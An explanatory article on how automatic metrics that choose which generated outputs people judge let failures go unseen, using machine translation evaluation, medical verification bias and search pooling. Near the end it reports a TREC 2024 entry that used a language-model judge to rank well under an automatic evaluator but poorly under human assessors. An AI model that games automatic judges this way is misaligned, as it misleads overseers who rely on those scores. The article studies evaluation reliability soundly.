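# How automatic metrics that choose outputs for human evaluation hide failures

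## Why people judge only some outputs, and how those are chosen

In human evaluation of generated text, people read and score what a translation system, summariser or chatbot has written. This is slow and expensive, so people usually judge only some of the outputs, where an output is one model's response to one input. Some evaluators use an automatic metric, a program that scores outputs without a person, to choose which ones people read. If the metric gives a bad output a good score, the people who could have caught the mistake may never read that output. How much this matters depends on what the evaluation is for and how the metric's scores are used to choose outputs.

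### Why the human score is the standard

Generated text has no single correct version. A sentence can have several equally correct translations, for example, and a program that compares an output with one reference text will mark down a good output for using different words. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (Zouhar, Cui and Sachan, 2025) gives this as the reason that evaluating natural language generation (NLG) ultimately relies on human annotators. Researchers therefore treat the human score, a person's judgement of an output, as what a metric should predict.

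Many of the best-documented cases come from machine translation, which has had a public yearly evaluation since 2006 at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, originally a workshop. In its general translation task, the organisers release newly collected texts, teams submit their systems' translations, and people score them. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with 60 systems. Participants submitted 36 of these, and the organisers added 24 language models and online services. For most language pairs, the annotators used error span annotation. An annotator highlights each error in the translation, labels it minor or major, and then gives the whole segment (usually a paragraph of about 100 words) a score from 0 to 100. Annotators mark the errors first because seeing them should make the scores steadier.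 Two language pairs used an older and more detailed scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics, in which the annotator also assigns each error to a category and a formula calculates the score from the weighted errors.

WMT's human scores are also used to evaluate metrics. A related task at the conference ranks metrics by how well they correlate with the human scores, and it does so again this year (WMT, 2026). Human scores are imprecise, though. In 2025, the correlation between annotators who had scored the same control texts ranged from 0.17 for English to Maasai to 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic. Still, when human and automatic results disagree, researchers trust the human results. One such disagreement involved Shy-hunyuan-MT, a submitted system that came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair but placed considerably lower in the human evaluation.

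### What judging everything would cost

Kocmi and colleagues call a full manual evaluation infeasible. In the 14 language pairs for which they list annotation times, annotators made about 106,000 judgements, taking from 23 seconds per segment (English to Ukrainian) to 101 seconds (English to Italian). Multiplying the counts by the times gives roughly 2,100 hours of work, even though the organisers had already narrowed the field to about 18 systems per language pair and kept only half of the test set.

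Annotation time grows quickly because comparing models requires scoring whole items, where an item is one input and the outputs of all the models compared on it. In English to Japanese, one more item meant scoring 19 translations twice each, at about 89 seconds per score, which is nearly an hour of annotation for one paragraph of source text.

Researchers usually choose outputs for human evaluation at random. Ruan, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Better than Random*, checked 1,404 papers from three computational linguistics conferences and found 270 in which people had judged a subset of the data. In 60.7% of these, the researchers had sampled at random. In the other 39.3%, they did not mention how they had chosen the subset.

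Random selection can mislead when the sample is small. Ruan and colleagues drew five random subsets from each of 16 datasets that already had human scores. In 87.5% of the datasets, the ranking of the models changed from draw to draw. That figure probably overstates the problem, since a swap between two nearly equal models counts as a change, but some of the changes were large. On SummEval, a set of scored summaries, the coherence rankings from three random draws correlated with the full ranking at 0.85, 0.65 and 0.33, where 1 would mean the same order. Ruan and colleagues also point out that a researcher can draw several times and keep the subset that suits them.

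Their remedy uses a metric only to spread the sample across the range of predicted quality. They sort the items by predicted quality, divide the sorted list into as many buckets as there are items to judge, and take one item from each bucket, so high-scoring items keep their share of the sample. Most other proposals for improving on random selection rely more on the metric and don't preserve that share.

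### The kinds of metric

The oldest metrics match strings in an output against a reference translation. BLEU counts the short word sequences the two share, and chrF does much the same with character sequences. Neither has to learn from human scores, which is why the WMT organisers fell back on a variant of chrF for Bhojpuri and Maasai, two languages for which nobody had shown that newer metrics are reliable.

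Trained metrics such as COMET and MetricX are neural networks that learn from earlier human scores to predict the score a person would give an output. They take in the source text, the output and usually a reference. Their scores match human scores better than string-matching scores do. However, they learn about errors largely from outputs that people have already scored, and a new model may fail in ways that those outputs did not contain.

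Quality estimation scores a translation without a reference. CometKiwi, for example, uses only the source and the output, so an evaluator can run it on texts that no human has translated. A known flaw is that it can score fluent output in the wrong language too highly.

A language model can also act as the judge. GEMBA prompts GPT-4 for a score, and in 2025 the WMT organisers used a version of it with two judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. Command A scored the human reference translations into Icelandic about 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, while human annotators ranked those translations above every machine system.

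These categories overlap. A language model that judges outputs without a reference is also doing quality estimation, and recent versions of MetricX and COMET can run with or without one. In practice, the choice of metric depends on whether references exist. WMT expects that many language pairs in the 2026 task will have no human reference, so string matching can't be used for them. Any kind of metric used for selection usually gives each output a single score, and two outputs with quite different faults can get the same score.

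### What the judgements are for

An evaluator may want to know how good a model's outputs are on average, which of several models is best, or how a model fails. People often call all three "human evaluation", but they require different samples of outputs.

To estimate average quality, the sample has to be representative of all the outputs. If people judge mostly hard items, the estimate will be too low unless it is corrected for how the items were chosen. For example, the WMT 2025 organisers deliberately selected difficult source texts in the news, speech and social media domains, so the scores in those domains are a poor guide to how the same systems handle an ordinary news story.

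Ranking models requires items on which they differ. An item adds little to a ranking if every model handles it very well or every model handles it very badly. Zouhar and colleagues look for a subset on which the human ranking of the models is as close as possible to the ranking on the full test set. They evaluate the subset by soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how closely the model comparisons on the subset, with their statistical confidence, match those on the full set.

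To find failures, people need to read the outputs most likely to be bad, and a random sample may include few of these when failures are rare. If 2% of outputs contain a serious error, a random sample of 100 will contain two of them on average, and about one time in eight it will contain none. This is the main appeal of using a metric to select suspicious outputs. WMT also looks for failures with test suites, each a set of inputs that researchers build to test one difficulty, such as terminology or grammatical gender. These suites, which added 72,449 source segments in 2025, are good at finding the kinds of failure that researchers anticipated.

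Choosing items to rank models can conflict with choosing items to find their failures. Suppose that every model mistranslates the name of the same drug in the same way. The item barely helps to rank the models, so a selector (the rule that decides what goes to human judges) would be right to leave it out for that purpose. But it may be the most important item in the test set for someone who wants to know whether the models are safe to use in a hospital. A selector can therefore score very well on soft pairwise accuracy even when no judge sees a failure that all the models share.

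### How a metric's score enters the choice

Say that a metric has scored 1,000 outputs, and there is money for 200 judgements.

With a hard cut-off, the evaluator chooses a score and sends every output below it to people. Outputs above it are accepted without anyone reading them. The evaluator can't control how many outputs people have to read, which may turn out to be 90 or 400. Zouhar and colleagues criticize the method for this, and mention an earlier evaluation of this type in which annotators skipped the items where automatic metrics had reported no errors.

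Another way is to rank everything and work down the list until the money runs out. Zouhar and colleagues set this up formally. Each item *x* has a utility *U(x)*, which is an estimate of how much it would contribute to the evaluation, and a cost *C(x)*. With a budget *B*, the task is to choose *z(x)* = 1 (judge the item) or 0 (leave it) so as to

maximise Σ *z(x)* · *U(x)*, subject to Σ *z(x)* · *C(x)* ≤ *B*.

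If all items take equally long to annotate, sorting them by utility and taking them from the top solves this exactly. But some translation items take less than ten seconds and others more than three minutes. With unequal times, the choice becomes a knapsack problem, which in practice requires an approximate solver. The formula also assumes that utilities add up, although an evaluator learns little more from two near-identical items than from one. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge this but report that the assumption works well enough in their experiments. If utility just means a low score, people in the example read the 200 lowest-scoring outputs, so there is still a score cutoff, but it now depends on the budget.

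The evaluator can also choose outputs at random, using the metric's score to adjust each output's inclusion probability, which is the chance, fixed by the sampling design, that it goes to a human judge. The score can raise or lower this probability, but never to zero. In the example, each of the 300 lowest-scoring outputs might have a 1 in 2 chance and each of the other 700 a 1 in 14 chance, which gives 150 and 50 judgements on average. WMT plans a similar scheme for whole systems in 2026, gradually sampling weaker systems less often. The organisers adopted it so that they would no longer have to drop systems based on automatic scores.

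Suppose the metric gives a very high score to a serious mistranslation. The chance that a person reads it is zero under the cut-off or the ranking, 1 in 14 under the lottery, and 1 in 5 under a plain random sample of 200. Even the lottery, the most careful of the metric-guided designs, therefore makes this failure harder to find than using no metric at all, and it is worth using only if it finds enough of the other failures.

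### The warning of 2025

Zouhar and colleagues recommend several metric-based selectors, but they acknowledge a problem among their paper's limitations. A model may do badly on certain types of item in a way that the automatic metric does not detect. The selector then does not send those items to human judges, because their scores suggest no faults. This makes the metric's own biases harder to catch.

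They write that the problem arises mainly when the selector uses the average score, picking the items on which the models' outputs score lowest overall. They add that something similar could happen with selectors based on variance, which pick items on which the models' scores lie far apart, or on discrimination, which pick items that sharply separate models of nearly equal ability. They present all this as a thought experiment. A low-score selector misses failures with high scores almost by definition, but experiments would have to show how many real failures are lost that way and whether selecting by variance or discrimination would miss fewer.

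## How choosing by metric score hides failures

An invented example shows how sending only low-scoring outputs to human evaluators hides failures. A translation model has produced 10,000 outputs, and 500 of them (5%) contain a serious error. An automatic metric scores all 10,000, flags 1,000 as suspect, and accepts the other 9,000. People read every flagged output and correctly identify the 350 that contain a serious error. The other 150 failures are among the accepted outputs, which nobody reads.

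This is quite a good metric. About one in three flagged outputs is a failure, compared with one in twenty outputs overall. It flags 350 of the 500 real failures, a sensitivity of 70%. But the flagged outputs are misleading when the evaluator uses them to draw conclusions about all 10,000.

### What the flagged outputs can tell

If the evaluator counts every accepted output as good, the reported failure rate is 350/10,000, or 3.5%, instead of 5%. The assumption that the accepted outputs are good does a lot of work here. To see how much, drop it and let *F* be the unknown number of failures among the 9,000 accepted outputs. The failure rate is then

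(350 + *F*) / 10,000.

*F* can be anything from 0 to 9,000, so the rate can be anything from 350/10,000 = 3.5% to 9,350/10,000 = 93.5%. The human scores fit every value in this range equally well. The range is 90 percentage points wide because people did not read 90% of the outputs. The metric's sensitivity, 350/(350 + *F*), could also be anything from 3.7% to 100%.

A failure rate of 93.5% is implausible, but the reasons for rejecting it come from outside the evaluation, such as experience with the metric on other models. It is fairly safe to assume that accepted outputs fail no more often than flagged ones, 35% of which failed. This assumption limits *F* to 3,150 and lowers the upper bound to 35%, which is still seven times the true rate.

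Reading more of the flagged outputs only makes the evaluator more certain of the wrong rate. If people read a random 200 of them, the evaluator would estimate the reported rate at 3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.9% to 4.1%, which already excludes the true rate. Reading all 1,000 narrows the interval to exactly 3.5%, and having a second person check every judgement doesn't change that.

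The evaluator could instead move the cut-off so that the metric flags another 1,000 outputs. This narrows the bounds from 90 points to 80, because people now read outputs that the metric used to accept. But these are the outputs with the next-lowest scores, so if the metric gives a certain kind of failure very high scores, people will reach it last.

### A second model with a new kind of failure

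Suppose a second model has the same 500 failures plus 300 of a new kind, on inputs where the first model's outputs were good and accepted. Perhaps it leaves out a sentence whenever the source text contains a table. The metric flags only 30 of the 300 new failures.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that fail | 500 | 800 |
| Outputs the metric flags | 1,000 | 1,030 |
| Failures among flagged outputs | 350 | 380 |
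| Failures among accepted outputs | 150 | 420 |
| True failure rate | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| Reported failure rate | 3.5% | 3.8% |

The second model is worse by 3 percentage points, but the reported difference is 0.3 points, which most evaluators would treat as a tie. The new failures are a blind spot, a kind of failure that is kept from human judges because the metric scores it as acceptable. The metric's sensitivity is 70% for the old failures and 10% for the new ones, which gives 47.5% overall for the second model. Even a careful measurement of sensitivity on the first model would therefore give the wrong value for the second.

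The report can even rank the models in the wrong order. If the second model's developers had also fixed 100 of the old failures that the metric flags, the model would have 700 failures, and people would see 280 of them. Its reported failure rate would be 2.8%, lower than the first model's 3.5%, but its true rate would be 7%.

The comparison would have been accurate if both models had had the same number of hidden failures. The difference between the true failure rates is the reported difference plus the difference in hidden failures, here 0.3 + 2.7 = 3.0 points. So evaluators can still rank models with a metric that misses many failures if it misses about as many for each model, but they can't use it to estimate the failure rate itself.

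### Verification bias in medical testing

Medical researchers call the same problem verification bias. It arises when patients who test negative on a cheap test seldom get the definitive examination because it is costly or invasive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy to men whose blood level of prostate-specific antigen exceeds a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so researchers know little about how many men below that threshold have cancer. In an evaluation of generated text, the metric corresponds to the blood test and the human judge's assessment to the biopsy.

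If researchers calculate a test's sensitivity only from patients who also had the definitive test, they overestimate it, because the data leave out most of the patients whose disease the test missed. In 1983, Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that works if some patients who tested negative also had the definitive test. It applies the rate of disease among those patients to everyone who tested negative.

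In terms of outputs, let *n*₁ and *n*₀ be the numbers of flagged and accepted outputs, and let *p*₁ and *p*₀ be the shares of failures among those that people actually read in each group. Then

corrected sensitivity = *n*₁*p*₁ / (*n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₀*p*₀).

Suppose people read the first model's 1,000 flagged outputs and 300 of its accepted outputs, and 5 of these 300 fail. They find 355 failures in total, and the metric flagged 350 of them, so the uncorrected sensitivity is 350/355, or 98.6%. But the 300 outputs represent all 9,000 accepted outputs. Scaling up the 5 failures gives 9,000 × 5/300 = 150, so the corrected sensitivity is 350/(350 + 150), or 70%.

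The bias instead lowers the estimate of specificity, the share of good outputs that the metric accepts. People read 945 good outputs, and the metric had accepted 295 of them, or 31%. After correction, the figure is 8,850 out of 9,500, or 93%. Without the correction, the metric appears to catch nearly all failures and raise many false alarms, but it actually misses three in ten failures and accepts nearly all good outputs.

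The 35% figure is a sound estimate of how often a flagged output fails, and it needs no correction. The review *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that a test's predictive values remain unbiased when only the test result determines who gets the definitive examination. An evaluator can therefore publish the figure, as long as readers don't mistake it for the metric's sensitivity.

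The correction assumes that only the metric's result influences which outputs people read, a condition statisticians call missing at random. The 300 accepted outputs that people read must therefore be typical of all 9,000. If people instead read 300 accepted outputs that users had complained about, and 60 of them failed, the formula would estimate 1,800 hidden failures and a sensitivity of 16%. If they chose short outputs to save time, the formula could instead underestimate the hidden failures. Random sampling ensures that the assumption holds.

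The correction can make a large difference in practice. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* examines a breast cancer test that uses cells drawn with a thin needle. Ignoring verification bias gave an estimated sensitivity of 97%, and the Begg and Greenes method lowered the estimate to 86%. The method also extends to several tests used together, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes for three screening tests, so it would suit an evaluation in which two or three metrics together decide which outputs people read.

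However, the corrected figure can be very unstable because it depends on the handful of failures found among accepted outputs, each of which represents many others (30 in the example). If the random 300 had contained 2 failures instead of 5, the corrected sensitivity would have been 85%, and with 8 it would have been 59%. Chance alone would produce a result at least this far off about one time in four. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 patients in which 10% had the definitive test. The test's true accuracy was 0.750, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The corrected values averaged close to 0.750 over 2,000 runs, but in five example runs they ranged from 0.550 to 0.852.

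They also discuss a published study of 435 women who took a test related to cervical cancer. Only 122 had the definitive examination, and among those 122, no one who had tested negative had the disease. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but one missed case would have lowered it to 70%. Audit sampling deals with how many accepted outputs people have to read to avoid this problem.

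If people read no accepted outputs, the correction is impossible. The share *p*₀ becomes 0/0, and no formula can recover it because every value from 0 to 1 fits the data. The evaluator is left with the earlier bounds of 3.5% and 93.5%. The evaluator could take *p*₀ from an earlier evaluation, but that assumes the new model fails in the same ways as the old one. Using the first model's rate of 5 in 300 for the second model gives an estimate of 5.3%, when the true rate is 8%.

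### Unjudged documents in search evaluation

Researchers who evaluate search engines have faced a similar problem for decades. To score a search system, they need to know which documents in a collection are relevant to each query, but no one can read half a million documents per query. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual workshop series that began in 1992, therefore uses pooling. Each participating system ranks the documents, and the organisers combine the top 100 or so from many systems into a pool. People judge only the documents in the pool, and the rest count as irrelevant.

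Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, examined whether this was fair. He concluded that comparisons between systems seemed reliable. But recall, the share of relevant documents that a system finds, was overestimated because the pools had probably missed many relevant documents. *Measuring the Reusability of Test Collections* (Carterette, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2010) reports that he found a pool could miss up to half of the relevant documents.

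To test the comparisons, Zobel took each system in turn, removed the relevant documents that only this system had added to the pool, and scored it again as if it had arrived after the judging. The scores changed by 0.5% on average for the TREC-5 collection and by 2.2% for TREC-3. Individual differences could be larger, up to 19% in TREC-3 according to *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012). A summary of his study by NIST, the US standards institute behind TREC, says the ranking held up despite the many missed documents because they were spread roughly evenly across systems. They were spread very unevenly across topics, however, so scores for individual topics are less reliable than the overall ranking.

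A well-built pool can remain fair for a long time. In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) retested the TREC-8 collection of 1999, in which people had judged 86,830 documents from 71 sets of search results. They added five new sets of results, three of them from neural systems of a kind that didn't exist in 1999, along with old results that had never entered the pool. Assessors judged 3,842 more documents and found 158 relevant ones. The new judgments hardly changed the ranking of all 134 sets of results, and the rank correlation was above 0.99. This is good evidence that an old pool doesn't automatically score new kinds of systems unfairly. However, the evidence comes from one collection with unusually deep and varied pools, and people with good search skills had helped to produce some of the original results.

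*Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) describes a pool that would have underrated a system left out of it. The collection, AQUAINT, held about a million news stories, twice as many documents as TREC-8, and the pools took only the top 55 documents from each of 50 sets of results. One set came from a system that built its queries from documents already judged relevant in an older collection, instead of relying on the words in the topic's title. Of the 2,750 documents this system contributed, about 405 were relevant and had not been contributed by any other system. If its results had been left out of the pool, its score would have fallen from 0.266 to 0.202, and nobody would have known that the lower score was unfair.

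The cause was that the other systems favored documents containing the words of the query, as search systems usually do. A large collection has enough of these documents to fill the pool and crowd out relevant ones with different wording. On average, a word from a topic's title occurred in about 72% of the documents judged relevant in AQUAINT, compared with 59% for the same topics in the older collection and 53% in the documents that only the unusual system had found.

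Buckley and colleagues also explain why Zobel's test can miss such a bias. The test removes one system's contributions and checks how much that system's score changes. If all the systems favour title words, removing one changes little, because the others supply similar documents. For a TREC collection of 25 million web pages from 2005, the average change was only 3.9%, yet a title word occurred on average in about 90% of the documents judged relevant. They infer that this collection is biased too, but the evidence is circumstantial because no submitted system searched differently enough to expose the problem. Evaluators of text who compare several similar metrics have the same problem, because the metrics can agree even when they all miss the same failures.

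### Pooling with language-model judges

Language models have made it affordable to judge many more documents. Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, had GPT-4.1 judge every document that any of 11 search systems placed in its top 100, on four datasets. To measure the errors the old method would have caused, they removed the documents that only one family of systems had found and counted them as irrelevant. This put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order: 10 on a biomedical dataset, 8 and 1 on two financial ones, and none on the fourth. Judging each new system's documents as it arrives removed all 19 errors. The errors appear to be differences from the ranking that GPT-4.1's own judgments produced on the full pool, in which case judging the added documents would remove them almost by definition.

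It also replaces unjudged documents with ones that a program may have misjudged. On the biomedical dataset, where experts had judged many documents, the language model's scores and the human judgements put 43 of 55 pairs of systems in the same order. On the other three datasets, they agreed on 49 or 50 pairs. When Nelson and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge instead, 27% of the biomedical labels changed, but the ranking of the systems stayed fairly similar.

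Language models' mistakes in this task also tend to be concentrated in particular kinds of query. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) finds that disagreements with human assessors cluster by subject and are worst for ambiguous queries, policy questions and requests for definitions. As with the second model's new failures in the example, a metric can be right on most outputs and wrong on nearly all outputs of one kind.

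Some evaluators divide the judging between people and a language model. *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (Otero and Parapar, 2026) gives people the top three documents from each system and leaves ranks four to ten to the model. The paper measures how well the resulting labels reproduce the decisions about which systems differ significantly, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. On one collection, adding labels from a model that had seen a few human judgements raised agreement from 0.73 to as much as 0.93. On TREC-8, agreement was 0.83 when the remaining documents were left unjudged and at most 0.73 when the model judged them in the same way.

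The closest arrangement to a metric that chooses outputs for human evaluation comes from TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems answer questions using documents they retrieve. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) describes four ways of judging the pools of retrieved passages. In one of them, a language-model judge called UMBRELA discarded the passages it considered irrelevant, and assessors saw only the rest. Because this looked to the assessors like ordinary judging with smaller pools, they couldn't tell when a relevant passage was missing. Someone who reads only the outputs a metric flags likewise can't tell when it has missed a failure.

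### Where the comparison with search breaks down

The most important difference is the direction of the error. In search evaluation, an unjudged document counts as irrelevant, so a system that finds relevant documents outside the pool gets a lower score than it deserves. Buckley and colleagues call this a conservative problem, because if a new system beats the published results despite it, the claim that the system is better still holds. In metric-guided evaluation, an unread output counts as good, so a model with hidden failures gets a higher score than it deserves, and a claim that it has improved may be false for that reason.

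Search evaluation also has more chances to find what it missed, because many systems search the same documents and a relevant document that one overlooks may reach the pool through another. A mistranslation appears in only one model's output, so if the only metric gives it a good score, no human judge will see it. Using several different metrics restores some of this protection, although Buckley and colleagues found that even search systems that differed a good deal shared a preference.

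Search researchers can also report how much a result depends on the unjudged documents. Carterette and colleagues give each one a probability *p* of being relevant, estimated from the documents people have judged, and calculate a confidence interval for the system's score. An unjudged document near the top of the ranking adds an amount proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of one common measure. Counting the document as irrelevant sets *p* to 0, which removes this uncertainty from the result. An evaluator of text who counts accepted outputs as good also leaves out the uncertainty about them. Estimating *p* from flagged outputs alone would be risky, though, because accepted outputs may fail in different ways.

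### How the blind spot sustains itself

The metric's developers may use the new human scores to check it or to train a better version. If those scores cover only flagged outputs, they include the metric's false alarms but none of its misses. In the example, the developers have 350 correct alarms and 650 false ones. With no misses in the data, the metric's sensitivity on it is 350/350, or 100%, and the only fault they can see is that the metric flags too much.

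Training on this data pushes the metric towards flagging fewer outputs. Suppose that the new version flags 500 of the first model's outputs, of which 330 fail. It accepts 20 more failures than the old version did, so sensitivity drops from 70% to 66%. It still looks like a big improvement, because the share of flagged outputs that fail rises from 35% to 66%. The reported failure rate also falls, from 3.5% to 3.3%, although the model hasn't changed. If the developers train the next version only on those 500 flagged outputs, the 20 additional missed failures won't be in its training data either.

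The model's developers can unintentionally increase the share of failures that stay hidden, because they fix the failures that human judges report, and the judges report only what the metric flagged. If the developers fix 300 of the 350 failures that the original metric flags, the reported failure rate drops from 3.5% to 0.5%, while the true rate drops from 5% to 2%. The model is better, but 75% of its remaining failures are now hidden, up from 30%. The metric's sensitivity has fallen to 25%, although the metric itself hasn't changed.

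The problem is more serious when a system is built to score well on the metric. At TREC in 2024, a team from the University of Waterloo prompted a language model to act as a relevance judge and used it to reorder the pooled documents. Otero and Parapar report that this entry ranked 5th under UMBRELA's judgments and 28th under human ones. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) cites the case as evidence that participants can manipulate an automatic evaluation whose workings are public. The gap came to light because TREC also had human assessments.

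## Which errors automatic metrics pass as acceptable

Some kinds of error barely change a metric's score, so people who see only the outputs it flags may never learn that these errors occur, even when they are common. Most of the evidence comes from machine translation. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers documented several such kinds of error in metrics that newer versions have partly replaced. Tests in 2025 found similar weaknesses in newer metrics and in language models used as judges.

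### Changed numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for COMET's weaknesses by using it to select translations. They drew 100 candidate translations of each sentence from a model, scored each candidate against the others with COMET, and kept the one with the highest average score. The selected translations often contained wrong numbers or names. In one, a musician left his band in 1980 instead of 1970. With a 2021 version of COMET, 16.6% of the numbers were wrong, compared with 7.2% for a 2020 version and 4.4% and 4.6% for the string-matching metrics BLEU and chrF++.

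They then added errors to good translations and measured how far the 2020 version of COMET lowered its score. With two human references, changing a number lowered the score by 0.068 on average, changing a person's name by 0.123, and changing an ordinary noun by 0.360. COMET penalised completely wrong output much more, scoring an unrelated sentence about 2 points below the correct translation.

Suppose a good German to English translation scores 0.60, and people read every output that scores below 0.40. Replacing a noun with another noun lowered German to English scores by 0.496 on average, which would bring this translation down to about 0.10, so people would read it. Replacing a whole number lowered scores by 0.111. The translation would still score about 0.49, so nobody would read it, even if the number were the dose of a drug.

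Amrhein and Sennrich tried to make COMET more sensitive to wrong numbers and names by retraining it with about 61,000 extra examples that contained planted errors of both kinds. This helped, but the retrained metric still penalised a changed digit much less than a changed letter in a noun. They suspect that the language model underneath COMET represents different numbers almost identically. They tested only COMET, and only between English and German, so their figures can't be applied to other metrics or language pairs.

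### Missing and invented text

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, planted many kinds of error in human-written texts. A metric failed a test if the damaged texts scored no worse on average than the originals. The quality-estimation version of COMET failed the tests for translations with the end cut off and for source text copied without translation. Several summarization metrics also failed when the end of a summary was cut off.

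Metrics miss some of these errors because of how they work. MAUVE, a metric for open-ended writing, represents each text by a language model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word). With GPT-2 as that model, replacing ten tokens at the start of each text with random ones lowered the score only from 0.961 to 0.949, while replacing ten at the end lowered it to 0.005. GPT-2 relies mostly on nearby words, so its state at the last token has lost most of the information about the start. With RoBERTa, which draws on the whole text, replacing ten tokens at the start lowered the score from 0.969 to 0.037.

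The test is too lenient for choosing a metric to select outputs for human evaluation, because a metric passes if its average score drops at all, even if every damaged output still scores above the cut-off.

Translation models also hallucinate, meaning that they invent text unrelated to the source. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) studied hallucinations that occur on unaltered input and found that quality estimation could not tell them apart from less serious errors. The best detector was the probability that the translation model assigned to its own output. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) likewise reports that a detector using the translation model's internal workings did much better than one using quality-estimation scores. A strict quality-estimation cut-off might still flag most hallucinations, but people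 would also have to read many outputs with minor errors.

Partly invented translations are harder to catch. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes four challenge sets, which are collections of examples that research teams build to make metrics fail. One, CoDrift, has 3,326 examples, including translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. The metrics CometKiwi and MetricX often gave such translations high scores.

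### Text in the wrong language

*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) found that COMET could score a translation entirely in the wrong language far higher than an empty output or a random sentence in the right language, especially when the wrong language was similar to the right one. The paper recommends running a language-identification program first and giving any output in an unexpected language a score of 0.

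This problem affected WMT's evaluation in 2025. Some systems produced Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, Serbian in Latin instead of Cyrillic script, or a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri. The automatic filter used before the human evaluation did not flag these errors. Lavie and colleagues then tested whether metrics could detect catastrophic translations, defined as those a human annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. They measured this with F1, which is high only if a metric detects most of the failures and raises few false alarms. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

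| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 98 | 78 | 86 | 46 | 13 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 | 49 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 | 54 | 15 |
| CometKiwi | 84 | 58 | 55 | 41 | 13 |
| GEMBA-v2 (GPT-4.1 mini) | 76 | 25 | 29 | 47 | 14 |
| Control metric using only the source text | 76 | 18 | 8 | 26 | 13 |

The control metric never uses the translation, yet it reaches 76% for Arabic. Flagging every translation would also give 76% if about 61% of them were catastrophic, so Claude 4's 77% is little evidence that it can recognise the wrong dialect. The gap between people and metrics is clearer for Serbian and Bhojpuri. But for Icelandic, GPT-4.1 agreed with the first annotator more than the second annotator did. For Russian, the two annotators hardly agreed on which translations were catastrophic.

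These figures are also a best case, because Lavie and colleagues used the human scores to find the cut-off with the highest F1 for each metric. An evaluator can't do that before people have judged any outputs.

*MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) also tested metrics on empty strings and language variants. Lavie and colleagues report that some metrics gave unexpected scores to empty strings, which a program can detect without a metric.

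### Unfamiliar domains and languages

Trained metrics may work less well on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024) tested this on a new set of biomedical translations in 11 language pairs, with errors marked by annotators. Agreement with human judgments fell much more for trained metrics than for string-matching metrics, and more than for metrics that use a language model but no human scores.

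Something similar may have happened at WMT in 2025, when the organisers chose harder and longer texts and more varied languages. chrF and two metrics that measure similarity to the reference scored individual translations better than the trained metrics and nearly all the language-model judges. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and don't claim to have explained it. Li, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submissions on the SSA-MTE African Challenge*, tested metrics on translations involving Sub-Saharan African languages. Most metrics' correlations with human scores were below 0.4, and for Portuguese to Emakhuwa they were around 0.1. With a correlation that low, the outputs a metric flags are not much better than a random selection, and the evaluator would do better to select at random.

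### Errors that the reference shares

A metric that compares outputs with a reference can reward an output for repeating the reference's mistakes. WMT's annotators also score the human references, and *REBEAL* (2026) uses those annotations to count the errors in references from 2022 to 2024. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs in which the reference had ranked first with pairs in which it had ranked lower. String-matching and similarity metrics had 0.14 to 0.16 lower system-level agreement with people in the pairs with poorer references.

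WMT planned to make references for its 2026 metrics task either by having people correct machine translations or by generating and selecting them automatically. If a person correcting a translation misses an error, it stays in the reference, and other systems that make the same error will match the reference at that point.

### What language-model judges overlook

Language-model judges can also miss smaller errors in otherwise good translations. In another part of the 2025 task, metrics had to mark the exact words that were wrong. One entry, AIP, prompted OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to do this. In the 14 language pairs with a second human annotator, AIP found an average of 18% of the characters the first annotator had marked as wrong, while the second annotator found 48%. For English to Ukrainian, AIP found 7% and the second annotator 39%.

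These percentages exaggerate the problem for selection, because a judge needs to find only one error to flag an output. But the other main entries marked even less than AIP.

WMT's 2026 round added a task in which metrics must label each translation as error-free or not, which is closer to the decision a selector makes. The stated aim is to identify translations that can be published "without further human intervention". WMT evaluates the metrics with the Matthews correlation coefficient, a correlation between two sets of yes-or-no labels. This measures acceptance decisions better than a correlation between quality scores does, but it still combines all kinds of error in one number.

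### Systems built with the metric

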